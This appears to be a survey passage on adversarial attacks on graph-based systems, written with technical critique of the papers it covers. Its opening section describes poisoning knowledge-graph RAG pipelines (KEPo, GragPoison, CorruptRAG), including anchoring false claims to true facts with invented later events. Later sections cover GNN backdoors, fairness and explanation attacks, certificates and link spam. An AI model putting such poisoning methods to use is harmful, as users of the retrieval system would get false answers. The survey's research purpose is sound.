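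*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) found that RAG systems with a knowledge graph resist simple poisoning better than ordinary RAG does. It also introduced GragPoison, an attack on these systems that looks for relations several questions depend on and adds competing ones.

In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the resistance to how false statements enter the graph. A bare false claim often forms a small group of nodes with few links to the rest, so it ranks low in a search. Their attack, KEPo, therefore starts from a true fact and invents a series of later events that leads to the false claim. The true fact connects the story to the existing graph, and the dates make the false claim look like the most recent information.

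The table shows how often each attack made the system give the attacker's chosen answer, as a percentage averaged over three sets of questions. Microsoft GraphRAG can search individual nodes and edges (local) or summaries of groups of nodes (global).

| Attack | Ordinary RAG | HippoRAG 2 | Microsoft GraphRAG, local | Microsoft GraphRAG, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8 | 45.6 | 40.1 | 10.7 |
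| GragPoison | 79.5 | 46.9 | 53.8 | 10.7 |
| CorruptRAG | 79.9 | 52.4 | 54.1 | 18.7 |
| KEPo | 80.8 | 62.8 | 73.1 | 33.1 |

HippoRAG 2 resisted every attack better than ordinary RAG did, but KEPo still succeeded more often than not. Its success rate varied widely by subject, with 74.2% on one set of multi-step questions but only 41.1% on medical ones. Counting only questions that HippoRAG 2 had answered correctly before the attack lowers KEPo's average slightly, to 60.3%.

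The version of KEPo in the table also adds relations between the false stories for different questions, so they support one another. On HippoRAG 2 this raised the success rate by only 1.1 percentage points. Connecting the stories to real facts seems to matter much more. When Chen and colleagues removed the invented events before and after the true fact, the success rate on one dataset fell from 63.3% to 36.6% with local search in LightRAG, another graph-based system.

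A false passage can reach the language model without determining its answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested this with questions about building rules. When the attack used relations that several questions shared, the model's answers cited at least one false passage in 428 of 429 cases. This attack disrupted about half of the answers, but it produced the attacker's value in most repeats for only 22 of 150 targets. An attack written for the individual questions did so for 33.

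### Changing the stored graph directly

Park, Le and Cooper (2026), in *Hop-Decayed Influence*, assume an intruder who can change a system's stored data after it has built the graph, and who knows what kinds of questions to expect. The attack gives each node v the score

Influence(v) = Σ λ^d(s,v)

The sum runs over the starting entities s of all the expected questions, d(s, v) is the number of edges on the shortest path from s to v, and λ is 0.5. A starting entity adds nothing to the score of nodes more than four edges away from it. For example, a node one step from the starting entities of five questions scores 2.5, while a node that is the starting entity of only one question scores 1. Like Personalized PageRank, this score gives less weight to distant nodes, but it doesn't depend on how many paths lead to a node or how many other edges a walker could take.

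The intruder then attacks the highest-scoring nodes, for example by linking them to unrelated nodes or by altering stored scores. The best results against HippoRAG 2 were:

| Questions | Type of change | Items changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Stored scores | 49 of 311,419 (0.016%) | 94.44% |
| HotpotQA | False edges | 330 of 440,020 (0.075%) | 88.24% |

The smaller edit gives the more striking result, but that result has little to do with the graph, because an intruder who lowers the stored scores of top-ranked nodes and raises those of average ones changes the ranking directly. Only the HotpotQA result shows the effect of adding edges, and it is only slightly better than the 86.28% that Park and colleagues report for GragPoison in the same setting.

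Park and colleagues report that each change on HotpotQA affected 5.8 questions, which they define as the number of affected questions divided by the number of changes. With 330 changes, that would be about 1,900 affected questions, but they sampled only 1,000. The ratio would make sense if it counted a question once for every change that affected it. They also do not report how many questions the success rates cover.

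Park and colleagues tested two defences, which missed more than 99% of the changes. Both were designed to find suspicious text, so they could hardly detect false edges or altered numbers. A system could instead check stored scores and summaries against the data they came from, though Park and colleagues note that this would slow it down. They also acknowledge that many intruders would not have the write access the attack requires.

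Their success rates are not comparable with those for KEPo, because Park and colleagues count any correct answer that becomes wrong, whereas Chen and colleagues count only answers that match the one the attacker chose. The two studies also used different questions. PoisonedRAG's success rate against HippoRAG 2 was 81% to 86% by Park and colleagues' measure and 46% by Chen and colleagues'.

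## Experiments on attacks that leave predictions unchanged

The ranking attacks in the previous section do not limit changes to predicted labels. Some attackers, however, need the labels to stay the same. An operator who checks a model's accuracy after every update would notice many new errors, but might not notice that the model has become less fair or that the explanations of its decisions are misleading.

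Let f(G) be the labels that a model predicts on graph G, and let h(G) be some other output. The attacker looks for an edited graph G′ that solves this problem:

maximize the difference between h(G′) and h(G)

subject to f(G′) = f(G) and at most Δ edge flips

Many attackers only require overall accuracy to stay nearly the same, so individual predictions can change as long as the new errors and new correct answers roughly balance.

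### Changing the confidence

A label stays correct as long as the classification margin is positive, so an edit that changes each class's probability by less than half the margin leaves the label unchanged. The edit can still change anything else computed from the same network.

The simplest output to change is the model's confidence. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack graph neural networks (GNNs) that label whole graphs. Their measure of success is the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy over the groups. If a model is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.90, its calibration error is 0. If edits lower all these probabilities to 0.55 without changing any predicted label, the error rises to 0.35.

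The winning probability cannot fall below 0.5 with two classes, but with ten it can fall almost to 0.1, and the calibration error can rise to almost 0.8. This fits the finding by Dang and colleagues that models are more vulnerable if they are more accurate or have more classes.

A single edge flip can change the prediction by pushing the second most likely class past the first, so the attack explores several sets of edits at once and tries to restore the original label when an edit has changed it. Dang and colleagues report that the attack substantially raises calibration error while preserving accuracy.

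### Changing the explanation

A GNN explainer lists the edges that mattered most for a prediction. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a social network that flags a user as malicious. A good explanation would list the user's links to other malicious accounts. If an attacker then adds links from the user to ordinary people, the user is still flagged, but the explainer lists the new links and investigators suspect the wrong people.

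*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) shows how an attack can leave a prediction unchanged by adding messages that cancel each other. Suppose a network sums contributions from a node's neighbours, and two neighbours contribute 2 and 1 to the score of the predicted class. An attacker links the node to two more neighbours, which contribute 3 and −3. The score is still 3 and the label is the same, but the largest contribution now comes from a neighbour the attacker chose.

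Li, Pang and colleagues attacked three explainers that work in a similar way. Each gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts the numbers so that the GNN still makes its prediction when edges count only in proportion to them. The edges with the highest numbers form the explanation. The attacker knows the explainer's loss function and the original explanation, but not the explainer's internal parameters. Their stronger attack works as follows:

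1. Score every permitted flip by how much it should lower the numbers of the edges in the original explanation. Deleting those edges themselves is against the rules, since that would be a trivial way to succeed.
2. For each way to divide the budget between additions and deletions, make the flips with the highest scores.
3. Discard any edited graph that changes the prediction or noticeably alters the degree distribution.
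4. Run the explainer on the remaining graphs and keep the one whose explanation has changed most.

The table gives the percentage of edges in the original explanation that were missing from the new one. OGBN-Products is a large graph of products, and MUTAG is a set of molecules.

| Explainer | Products, random edits | Products, attack | Molecules, random edits | Molecules, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
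| GNNExplainer | 21.1 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 64.8 |
| PGExplainer | 7.7 | 36.1 | 44.7 | 64.8 |
| GSAT | 11.9 | 31.9 | 26.1 | 69.9 |

On the molecules, two flips were enough to replace about two thirds of the explanation. Having to keep the label unchanged barely restricted the attacker, because at most 7.7% of the edited graphs tried on the three real-world datasets changed the prediction. On the molecules, the edits also replaced 35% to 54% of the explanations from other types of explainers, compared with 11% to 18% for random edits.

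Random edits also damaged the explanations a lot, so these explainers are unstable even without an attacker. Molecules are a doubtful test because the edits may have changed which explanation is correct.

The attack was weaker when the attacker had to guess the explainer's loss function, replacing 49.0% of PGExplainer's edges on the molecules, hardly more than random edits did. The simple method of deleting the edges that the explainer ranked highest outside its explanation replaced 55.6%, though it requires the explainer's scores. This contradicts the paper's statement that the attack with a guessed loss still beats both simple methods.

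In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on generated graphs of 59 to 1,018 nodes, in which small shapes, such as houses and circles, are the correct explanations. They scored each explanation by dividing the number of edges it shares with the correct one by the number that appear in either. Their attack, GXAttack, requires full knowledge of the model and of the explanation method, PGExplainer. It follows the gradients of an objective that rewards changing the explanation and penalizes changing the prediction.

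GXAttack lowered the score by 0.09 to 0.27, for example from 0.64 to 0.38, with an average of 3.3 to 7.0 edge flips. It changed the predicted label for at most 0.2% of the targets, but shifted the probability of the predicted class by 0.09 to 0.16 on average. Flipping 15 random edges hardly affected the explanations. Rewiring 16 random edges near the target damaged the explanations far more than GXAttack did, but changed 16% to 27% of the predicted labels.

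The attack did less damage at nodes with confidence above 0.9. Li, Geisler and colleagues suggest that such nodes leave little room for changes that preserve the prediction. But a node at 0.95 can lose far more probability before its label changes than a node at 0.60 can. A better explanation is that the formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities flattens near 1. With two classes, a shift in the scores that lowers 0.60 to 0.50 lowers 0.95 only to 0.93.

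A control in the same experiments casts doubt on how much the attack misled the explainers. The researchers also scored an explainer that picks edges at random, which no attack can mislead. GXAttack's edits still lowered its score by 21% to 44%, compared with 30% to 46% for PGExplainer. The random explainer's losses must come from changes to the graph. The edits may have deleted some of the correct edges or added more wrong ones. The same changes probably account for much of PGExplainer's loss. Li, Pang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by forbidding the deletion of edges in the original explanation.

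Explanations can also matter to an attacker who wants wrong labels. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, found that GNNExplainer can help an inspector find the edges that an attacker added. Their attack, GEAttack, therefore changes both the prediction and the explanation, to make the added edges harder to find. It lowers accuracy on its targets, so it belongs with the attacks on accuracy.

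### Making a model less fair

Most fairness attacks keep accuracy about the same but change individual predicted labels. They have to change labels because fairness is usually measured by the parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, such as loan approvals.

Suppose two groups have 100 members each, and half of each group should get a loan. In each group, a model wrongly approves 10 people and wrongly rejects 10. It approves 50 people in each group, so the gap in approval rates is 0, and its accuracy is 80%. After an attack, it wrongly approves 20 people in one group and wrongly rejects 20 in the other. Its accuracy is still 80%, but it now approves 70 people in one group and 30 in the other, a gap of 40 percentage points.

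A group's approval rate can differ from the correct rate by no more than the model's error rate in that group. The more accurate the model is for both groups, the less an attacker can shift their approval rates.

Hussain, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, add links between nodes chosen by label and group. They report that this significantly reduces fairness without significantly reducing accuracy, even in models designed to be fair. Later papers call this attack FA-GNN.

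*Deceptive Fairness Attacks on Graphs via Meta Learning* (Kang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) presents FATE, an attack that uses gradients to choose which edges to flip. It works much like Metattack, but picks the flips with the largest estimated effect on the trained model's bias instead of its loss. The attacker knows the graph, the features, each node's group and the training labels.

The table shows accuracy and the parity gap, both in percent, for a graph convolutional network (GCN) trained after edits to 25% of the edges. Pokec is a social network, and the nodes in Bail are defendants.

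| Graph | No attack | Random additions | FATE | FA-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | 67.5 / 7.1 | 66.2 / 8.5 | 68.3 / 12.1 | 66.6 / 23.3 |
| Pokec-z | 68.4 / 6.6 | 68.3 / 7.3 | 68.5 / 8.6 | 65.5 / 22.3 |
| Bail | 93.1 / 8.0 | 91.4 / 8.3 | 92.1 / 9.1 | 89.8 / 5.2 |

FATE's effects were the hardest to detect from accuracy. On Pokec-n, FATE widened the gap by 5 points while accuracy rose slightly. On Bail, where the model makes few errors, the effect was small and accuracy fell by a point, although Kang and colleagues state that FATE raised accuracy on all three graphs.

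An attacker who can accept a small loss of accuracy would do better with FA-GNN on Pokec-n. It widened the gap by 16 points, more than three times as much as FATE, and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. But FA-GNN is unpredictable, and with edits to 5% of the edges it narrowed the gap from 7.1 to 3.3. Its edits may have favoured the group that was behind, which would close the gap at first and then open it in the other direction.

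FATE protects accuracy only indirectly. It trains the surrogate to predict well on the edited graph, but it does not penalize flips that make accurate prediction harder. Its choice of edges probably helps, because many of them join nodes of the same class, and such edges usually make labels easier to predict.

Kang and colleagues also attacked individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar predictions. The evidence that this attack worked is much weaker. On Pokec-n, FATE raised the measure of bias from 0.9 to between 1.1 and 1.7, but random additions raised it to between 1.1 and 1.6.

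In *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) explicitly limit how much the model's training loss can change. Their attack, G-FairAttack, tries candidate flips and scores each by how much it increases bias, minus a penalty for any change in the loss. Because the attacker does not know which model is in use, the surrogate model's training includes a fairness term meant to represent several kinds of fair model.

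The next table shows the accuracy and parity gap of already trained models before and after edits to at most 5% of the edges. All the models except the GCN use methods meant to make predictions fairer.

| Model | Facebook, before | Facebook, after | Pokec, before | Pokec, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.9 / 5.3 | 81.0 / 8.1 | 67.1 / 7.1 | 67.2 / 5.1 |
| Regularization | 80.4 / 3.1 | 81.0 / 6.8 | 66.8 / 2.4 | 66.0 / 6.0 |
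| FairGNN | 79.9 / 2.0 | 79.5 / 3.2 | 65.4 / 1.4 | 65.3 / 2.6 |
| EDITS | 79.3 / 0.3 | 78.2 / 5.6 | 64.7 / 1.9 | 64.9 / 4.3 |

The gap widened in seven of the eight cases, and accuracy never fell by more than about a point. The ordinary GCN on Pokec instead became fairer. The increase for FairGNN on Facebook is smaller than the standard deviation over three runs. The largest increase was for EDITS on Facebook, but the choice of edges contributed little to it, because random edits widened the gap almost as much, to 4.7 points. The random edits also reduced accuracy more than the attack did.

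NIFA, the attack in *Are Your Models Still Fair?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024), adds new nodes instead of changing links between existing ones. Luo and colleagues report that adding nodes equal to 1% of the graph significantly reduced fairness and only slightly affected accuracy. *Reassessing Fairness*, an independent reproduction study, confirmed this for standard GNNs but only partly supported the claim that NIFA outperforms earlier attacks. Luo and colleagues suggest regular fairness audits as one defence, which would measure fairness directly instead of relying on accuracy.

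### Hidden triggers

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern called a trigger in some of the training data, so that the model learns to give a chosen label to anything containing the trigger. In a graph, the trigger may be a small group of connected nodes. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) says an attack succeeds if graphs with the trigger get the attacker's label and the model remains about as accurate on clean graphs. The attack therefore changes predictions only on inputs that the attacker has prepared.

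*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) gives a short proof that an ideal backdoor is almost invisible in tests on clean data. Suppose the model with the backdoor gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present and otherwise agrees with a clean model. Then

error with backdoor ≤ error without it + P(trigger present and true label differs from the attacker's)

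where the probability refers to clean data. If the trigger occurs naturally in one molecule in 1,000, the backdoor lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A test on 1,000 molecules would include about one with the trigger. Real training may not produce such a clean split, and the planted examples could then also harm ordinary predictions.

Early attacks on graph classification replaced part of a graph with a trigger. *BadImplant* (2026) instead adds the trigger to the graph and lets the attacker choose among several target labels.

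The simplest way to plant a trigger is to give the altered examples a false label, but someone who checks the training labels could notice this. A clean-label attack alters only examples that already belong to the target class. This makes the backdoor harder to train, because the model can predict those examples' labels without the trigger. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) therefore designs triggers that the model will treat as important for its predictions, and limits the size of each trigger and the number of altered nodes.

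Triggers can still leave traces in the graph. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) proposes a defence that looks for nodes with unusually close relationships to one another or unusual influence on other nodes. Using a larger trigger or altering more nodes makes the attack easier to detect. The paper also tested clean-label triggers of a single node, which have no internal connections to find, and concluded that they succeed only with considerable drawbacks for the attacker.

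### The three aims compared

| Aim | Objective | Constraint | Measure of success | Effect on measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a ranking | Move a target up or down a list | Budget of edits | Places gained or lost | None required |
| Lower accuracy | Push the margin below zero at one node or many | Budget, sometimes also a similar degree distribution | Share of targets or of all nodes mislabelled | Clear drop if many nodes are affected, almost none for a single target |
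| Keep predictions or accuracy | Change confidence, explanations or fairness, or plant a trigger | Budget, plus fixed labels or nearly constant accuracy | Calibration error, share of the explanation replaced, parity gap, or success on inputs with the trigger | None, or a change of about a point |

All three kinds of attack can go unnoticed in measured accuracy. If an attacker changes the label of one of the 2,810 papers in Cora, accuracy falls by less than 0.04 percentage points.

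None of these experiments measured how far PageRank can move while a classifier's labels stay fixed. Such an attack should be possible in some cases. If a spammer builds a link farm for a target and copies the target's features to every page in the farm, the target's PageRank rises. A GNN that averages over neighbours would be averaging in more copies of the target's own features, so it would probably give the target the same label. An attacker limited to adding a few links between existing pages could use the exact PageRank formula to rank possible edits, then discard those that change a label. An experiment like this would show how much less the attacker can change PageRank when the labels must stay fixed.

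## Proofs that an attack must fail, and what they cost

A certificate is a proof that no set of edits within the attacker's budget can change a particular output. The proof must cover every graph the attacker could produce, and there are usually far too many to check one by one.

### Labels that depend on Personalized PageRank

In *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) solved this problem for models that compute labels with Personalized PageRank. In their main example, π-PPNP, a neural network scores each node for every class, using only that node's features. To label a node t, the model averages these scores over all nodes, weighting each node by its Personalized PageRank with restarts at t.

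Let h_u be node u's score for t's predicted class minus its score for a rival class. The predicted class stays ahead of the rival as long as the margin

m(t) = Σ π_u h_u

is above zero, where π_u is the Personalized PageRank of u. This margin compares scores before the model converts them to probabilities. Editing links changes π_u but not h_u, because the neural network does not use the links. The attacker therefore has to minimize a weighted sum of PageRank scores. If the lowest possible margin is above zero for every rival class, no permitted edit can change t's label.

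The attacker may flip only the links on a given list, and at most b_v of the links leaving any node v. Under these limits, policy iteration finds the exact worst case. The walker collects a reward of −h_u at each node u it visits, so the attacker wants it to visit nodes that favour the rival class:

1. For every node i, compute x_i, the total reward that a walker starting at i expects to collect before the next restart.
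2. For each node, average x over the nodes it currently links to. Adding a link to j helps the attacker if x_j is above this average, and removing one helps if x_j is below it.
3. Starting again from the original links, make the most helpful flips at each node v, up to b_v.
4. Repeat until the set of flips stops changing.

Suppose node t links to a and b, and a, b and c each link only to t. The value of h is 1 at t, a and b, but −3 at c. The attacker may flip t's links to a, b and c. With ε = 0.15, the worst cases are:

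| Flips allowed | Most harmful flips | Margin of t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.00 |
| 1 | add c | 0.39 |
| 2 | add c, remove a | 0.08 |
| 3 | add c, remove a and b | −0.84 |

The certificate for t's label therefore covers two flips but not three.

For a given pair of classes, the most harmful flips do not depend on where the walker starts, so they are the same for every node. With seven classes, 42 runs are enough to check every node in a graph. In a test with 10,000 controllable links, the program needed a few rounds and a few seconds. Because the method is exact, it also finds a successful attack on every node it cannot certify.

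### A limit on the whole graph

A limit of B flips in the whole graph makes the problem NP-hard, like the choice of the k best links to a page. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore compute a lower limit on the worst-case margin instead:

1. Add a helper node for every controllable link, with the actions on and off, as in the shortest-path method for PageRank. A linear program can then describe the walker's movements and the limits per node.
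2. Add constraints that count the flips. An exact count requires multiplying variables, which makes the program hard to solve.
3. Replace the exact count with a linear one. A flip at node i counts as w_i/W_i, where w_i measures how often the walker visits i and W_i is an upper limit on w_i.

If the walker visits a node half as often as this limit allows, a flip there therefore counts as only half a flip. The attacker in the linear program can thus make more than B flips, and is at least as strong as the real one. If the margin stays above zero against this attacker, the label is safe. Otherwise, the real attacker may or may not succeed.

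### Certified nodes and robust training

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the method on citation graphs, including Cora-ML, which has 2,995 papers and 8,416 links. At attack strength s, the attacker could flip up to d − 11 + s links at a node with d links. At s = 10, this limit is one fewer than the number of links the node has. At s = 6, the attacker can't flip any links at nodes with five or fewer. Cora-ML papers have only 2.8 links on average, so it would not be surprising if many nodes were certified at low strengths.

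The share of certified nodes fell as s rose. It was much higher against attackers who could only remove links than against those who could also add them. π-PPNP had more certified nodes than label propagation, which ignores features. Nodes surrounded by others of the same class were safer. Raising the reset probability ε increased the share of certified nodes, since more frequent restarts reduce the weight of distant nodes, and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%.

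Robust training can also use the certificate, by adding a penalty for nodes whose worst-case margin is low. Once policy iteration has found the worst graph, the PageRank scores on that graph directly give the gradient with respect to the class scores.

When the attacker could only remove links, robust training raised the share of certified nodes by about 13% at s = 10, the strength used in training. Accuracy, measured by F1 score, also rose on Citeseer, from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73 depending on the penalty.

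The proof assumes that the attacker cannot change node features or the network's weights. It therefore covers edits made after training (evasion) but not before (poisoning), since training on an edited graph could change the weights. Label propagation has no weights to train, so its certificate covers edits made at any time.

### Averaging over random edits

Random smoothing works with any graph neural network, but it certifies an altered version of the model. The method in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) makes many random copies of the graph, deleting each existing edge with probability p₋ and adding each absent edge with probability p₊. It then runs the model on all the copies and outputs the most common label.

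Suppose p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.001, and a node gets label A in 95% of the copies. An attacker then adds one edge. Before the attack, 99.9% of the copies lacked this edge, and now 60% do. In the worst case, the model gives label A only in copies without the edge. The share of A then falls to

0.95 × 0.6/0.999 = 0.57

which is still a majority. After two additions, the lower limit is 0.34, so the certificate no longer holds.

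Deletions are easier to withstand. If the attacker deletes an edge, the share of copies without it rises from 60% to 99.9%, so each such copy becomes 1.665 times as likely. The share of all other labels, originally 5%, can grow by at most this factor per deletion, so it is at most 38% after four deletions but could reach 64% after five. With these settings, the certificate covers four deletions but only one addition, which is a weakness against attacks such as Metattack that mostly add edges.

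Smoothing can also reduce accuracy, because the model has to work on badly damaged graphs. In the version of Cora with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, these settings would keep about 3,200 real links per copy and add about 3,900 false ones. Earlier smoothing methods used the same probability for additions and deletions, which at 0.6 would add more than two million false links. The program also has to estimate each label's share from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

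Smoothing can certify the labels of nodes and of whole graphs against edits to edges and features. According to *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, earlier certificates handled edges or features but not both, and worked only for node labels in a few kinds of model. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extended the method to attacks that weight edge additions and deletions differently. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses the same random flips as part of a more general scheme. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) still uses the method, to compare the certified accuracy of two networks on Cora.

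All these certificates consider one node at a time, which can make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a single flip can change the label of any one of 100 nodes, but each node requires a different flip. Checking each node separately certifies none of them, although an attacker with one flip can change only one label. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) bounds how many labels a single set of edits can change. If the certificate for each node comes from smoothing, the paper proves that no tighter collective bound is possible without further assumptions about the model.

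### Certificates against poisoning

A proof that certifies a model against poisoning has to account for changes in training. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by limiting how much of the training each edge can affect. Each edge is assigned to one of k groups by a fixed calculation on the features of the two nodes it joins. A separate network is trained on each group, and the networks vote on every label.

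Each edge belongs to only one group, so a flip can change only one network's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If 501 of 800 networks vote for a label and 200 vote for the runner-up, the label still wins after any 150 flips. With k groups, the method can guarantee a label against at most k/2 flips, so a strong guarantee needs many groups.

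This approach works well for images but badly for graphs, which have few edges to divide. On Cora-ML, with more than 50 groups, each group has almost no connections left. The networks then do no better than a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses only the nodes' features. Edge flips cannot affect an MLP, so a certificate is useful only if its certified accuracy is higher than the MLP's accuracy. Gosch and colleagues found that an earlier certificate of this kind, published by Li, Pang, Dong and Wang in 2025, did not meet this standard.

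Their solution is to add predicted edges to each group. A first network predicts labels using the group's few real edges. The program then adds edges between nodes that this network confidently places in the same class and trains a second network on the result. Each group uses only its own edges, so a flip still affects only one vote. This typically brought accuracy without an attack back to 70–80%, and the certified accuracy on Cora-ML and PubMed stayed above the MLP's for a range of budgets. The same approach works for poisoned labels, where the program divides up the labels and adds predicted ones.

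With 800 groups, each network on Cora-ML gets only about ten real edges, so nearly all the edges it trains on are predictions. An MLP trained using its own predicted edges would also be immune to edge flips, and it might do nearly as well. Gosch and colleagues compare their method with a plain MLP, which does not show how much the real edges contribute.

The method also requires training hundreds of networks, and adding edges takes too much computation on large graphs such as OGB-Arxiv. The method depends on linked nodes usually having the same label, so it is unsuitable for graphs where their labels tend to differ.

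### Why a certified label does not fix an order

A label certificate guarantees that the margin, a weighted sum of PageRank scores, stays above zero, but many different sets of scores can meet that condition. In the extreme case, the weight h is 1 at every node, so the margin is the sum of all the scores, which is always 1. No number of edge flips can then change the label, even if they reverse the ranking of the nodes.

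The same thing can happen when nodes disagree. In the example with a, b and c, the certificate for t's label covers two flips. Before the attack, the Personalized PageRank scores are 0.54 for t, 0.23 for a and b, and 0 for c. If the attacker removes t's link to a and adds one to c, a's score drops to 0 and c's rises to 0.23. Node a falls from tied for second to last, but t keeps its label.

Proving that an attack cannot reverse the order of two nodes requires a separate certificate. The 2/ε bound provides one when their scores are far enough apart, which is true of few pairs. Bojchevski and Günnemann's policy iteration could give an exact answer, although they used it only for labels. It works for any rewards and any restart distribution. With a reward of 1 at node j and −1 at node i, it finds the largest possible value of π_j − π_i under the per-node limits. If this value is below zero,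 j cannot overtake i.

Such a certificate would take more computation. Proving that no lower-ranked paper can overtake a given Cora-ML paper could require a separate run for each lower-ranked paper, up to 2,994 runs, whereas 42 runs can check the labels of all the papers. Many pairs of papers would also fail the test because their scores are nearly tied.

Ranking certificates already exist for text search. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) and *RobustMask* (2025) aim to prove that no document below place K can enter the top K, whichever words an attacker replaces within a limit. The proof only needs to show that the highest score an altered document could reach is below the score of the document in place K, because rewriting one document leaves the others' scores unchanged. In a graph, a single edge flip can change both of the scores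 being compared, so a proof has to consider them together.

### Restarting from trusted nodes

All the certificates above assume a limit on the number of edits, but a spammer can create thousands of pages at almost no cost. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton et al., 2023) therefore lets the spammer add any number of pages and links for free. The spammer pays only to take over existing pages, and cannot take over those in a trusted set.

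The operator of the ranking can make some pages more expensive to take over, for instance by having people watch them. The costs of all untrusted pages add up to 1. A ranking method is σ-spam resistant if the operator can always set the costs so that

cost of the pages taken over ≥ σ × total score of the spammer's pages

whatever the spammer does. A higher σ is better for the operator.

Ordinary PageRank has zero spam resistance, as does any other method that treats trusted pages like the rest. A spammer can copy the entire web, and the method cannot distinguish the copy from the original.

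Personalized PageRank with restarts at a trusted page is ε-spam resistant, where ε is the probability of a restart at each step. New pages receive no score unless the walker reaches them through a page that the spammer has taken over. The walker can then stay on the spammer's pages until the next restart, on average 1/ε steps later. At ε = 0.15, a spammer who takes over pages that originally held 1% of the total score can therefore gain at most 6.7%. The cost of taking over a page should be proportional to its original score, so the operator can use these scores to decide which pages to watch most closely.

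But pages close to the trusted page score too high. Farach-Colton and colleagues measure this by comparing each page's score with the share of time that a walker without restarts would spend there. The distortion is the largest factor by which the two differ on any page, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. They count any value below 1/n^δ as 1/n^δ, where δ is at least 1, so that errors in negligible scores do not matter.

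In a graph of 101 pages that all link to one another, every page should score 0.0099. With restarts at one trusted page and ε = 0.15, that page scores 0.157 and the others 0.0084, a distortion of about 16. On larger graphs of this kind, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of pages.

Min-PPR reduces this bias by using several trusted pages. It computes Personalized PageRank from each of them separately, takes each page's lowest score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two trusted pages in the example, every page's lowest score is 0.0084, so rescaling makes all the scores correct. The method works less well if the trusted pages are close together, because the same neighbours then score too high from each of them. Farach-Colton and colleagues prove that the result is a PageRank with the same ε but a different restart distribution.

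Their main results apply to graphs with a short mixing time T, where a walker soon forgets its starting point:

| Method | Spam resistance | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PageRank | 0 | Very high on some graphs |
| Personalized PageRank, one trusted page | ε | Usually high |
| Min-PPR, k trusted pages | At least ε/(3k) | At most 1 + 210εδT log₂ n, with probability at least 1 − n/4^k |
| Score only for trusted pages | Unlimited | Usually very high |

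The limit on distortion applies when an operator picks the trusted pages at random, with probabilities given by any PageRank with the same ε. It also requires 210εδT log₂ n to be at most 1. No graph with three or more pages meets this condition at ε = 0.15. For a million pages, ε would have to be below about 0.00024 even if T were 1.

Such a small ε greatly weakens the spam resistance. Fifteen trusted pages would bring the chance of failure below 0.1%, but the guaranteed resistance would be only about 0.000005, too low to rule out a spammer gaining the entire score by taking over six pages of average cost. Farach-Colton and colleagues conclude that Min-PPR resists spam almost as well as Personalized PageRank, but that comparison uses the same small ε for both.

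*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example from which we can calculate how much lowering ε helps a spammer. All pages link to one another, restarts go to one trusted page, and a spammer takes over another page and makes it link only to itself. With a million pages, the spammer's page scores about 5.7 times the average at ε = 0.15 and more than 4,000 times the average at ε = 0.00024.

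Spam resistance limits the spammer's total score but not their rank. Even at ε = 0.15, the spammer's page in this example ranks second out of a million, behind only the trusted page.

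## Manipulated links in deployed systems

Spammers and merchants add false links to the graphs behind search engines, citation databases, social networks and online shops. In the documented cases, they mostly wanted a page, paper or product to look more popular or rank higher. Their gains are harder to establish because companies rarely reveal how they compute rankings.

### Links between web pages

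Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, define web spam as actions meant to mislead search engines into ranking pages higher than they deserve. In *Link Spam Alliances*, they show that spammers who each own a link farm can all gain by connecting their farms. In the earlier example with 1,000 farm pages, the target reached at most 460 times the average score. If two such targets link only to each other instead of back to their farms, each scores about 851 times the average. This does not contradict the result for link bombs, because the members of a link bomb all promote the same page.

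These gains follow from PageRank's formula, but nobody has measured them in a working search engine. Google's current spam policies define link spam as creating links to or from a site mainly to manipulate search rankings. Examples include buying links, trading them excessively, posting them in forum comments and creating them with automated programs. Hackers also add hidden links to other people's sites. Google accepts paid links if the site marks them with a tag such as "sponsored".

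Some spammers publish on a site that already ranks well instead of manipulating links. Google may demote such pages after a human review, but in the European Economic Area it now only ranks them separately from the rest of the site.

Google looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers, and an offending site may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google can also cancel the effect of spammy links, which amounts to deleting those edges from the graph it uses for ranking. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (2026) quotes Google's warning that a site can never regain the ranking benefit of such links.

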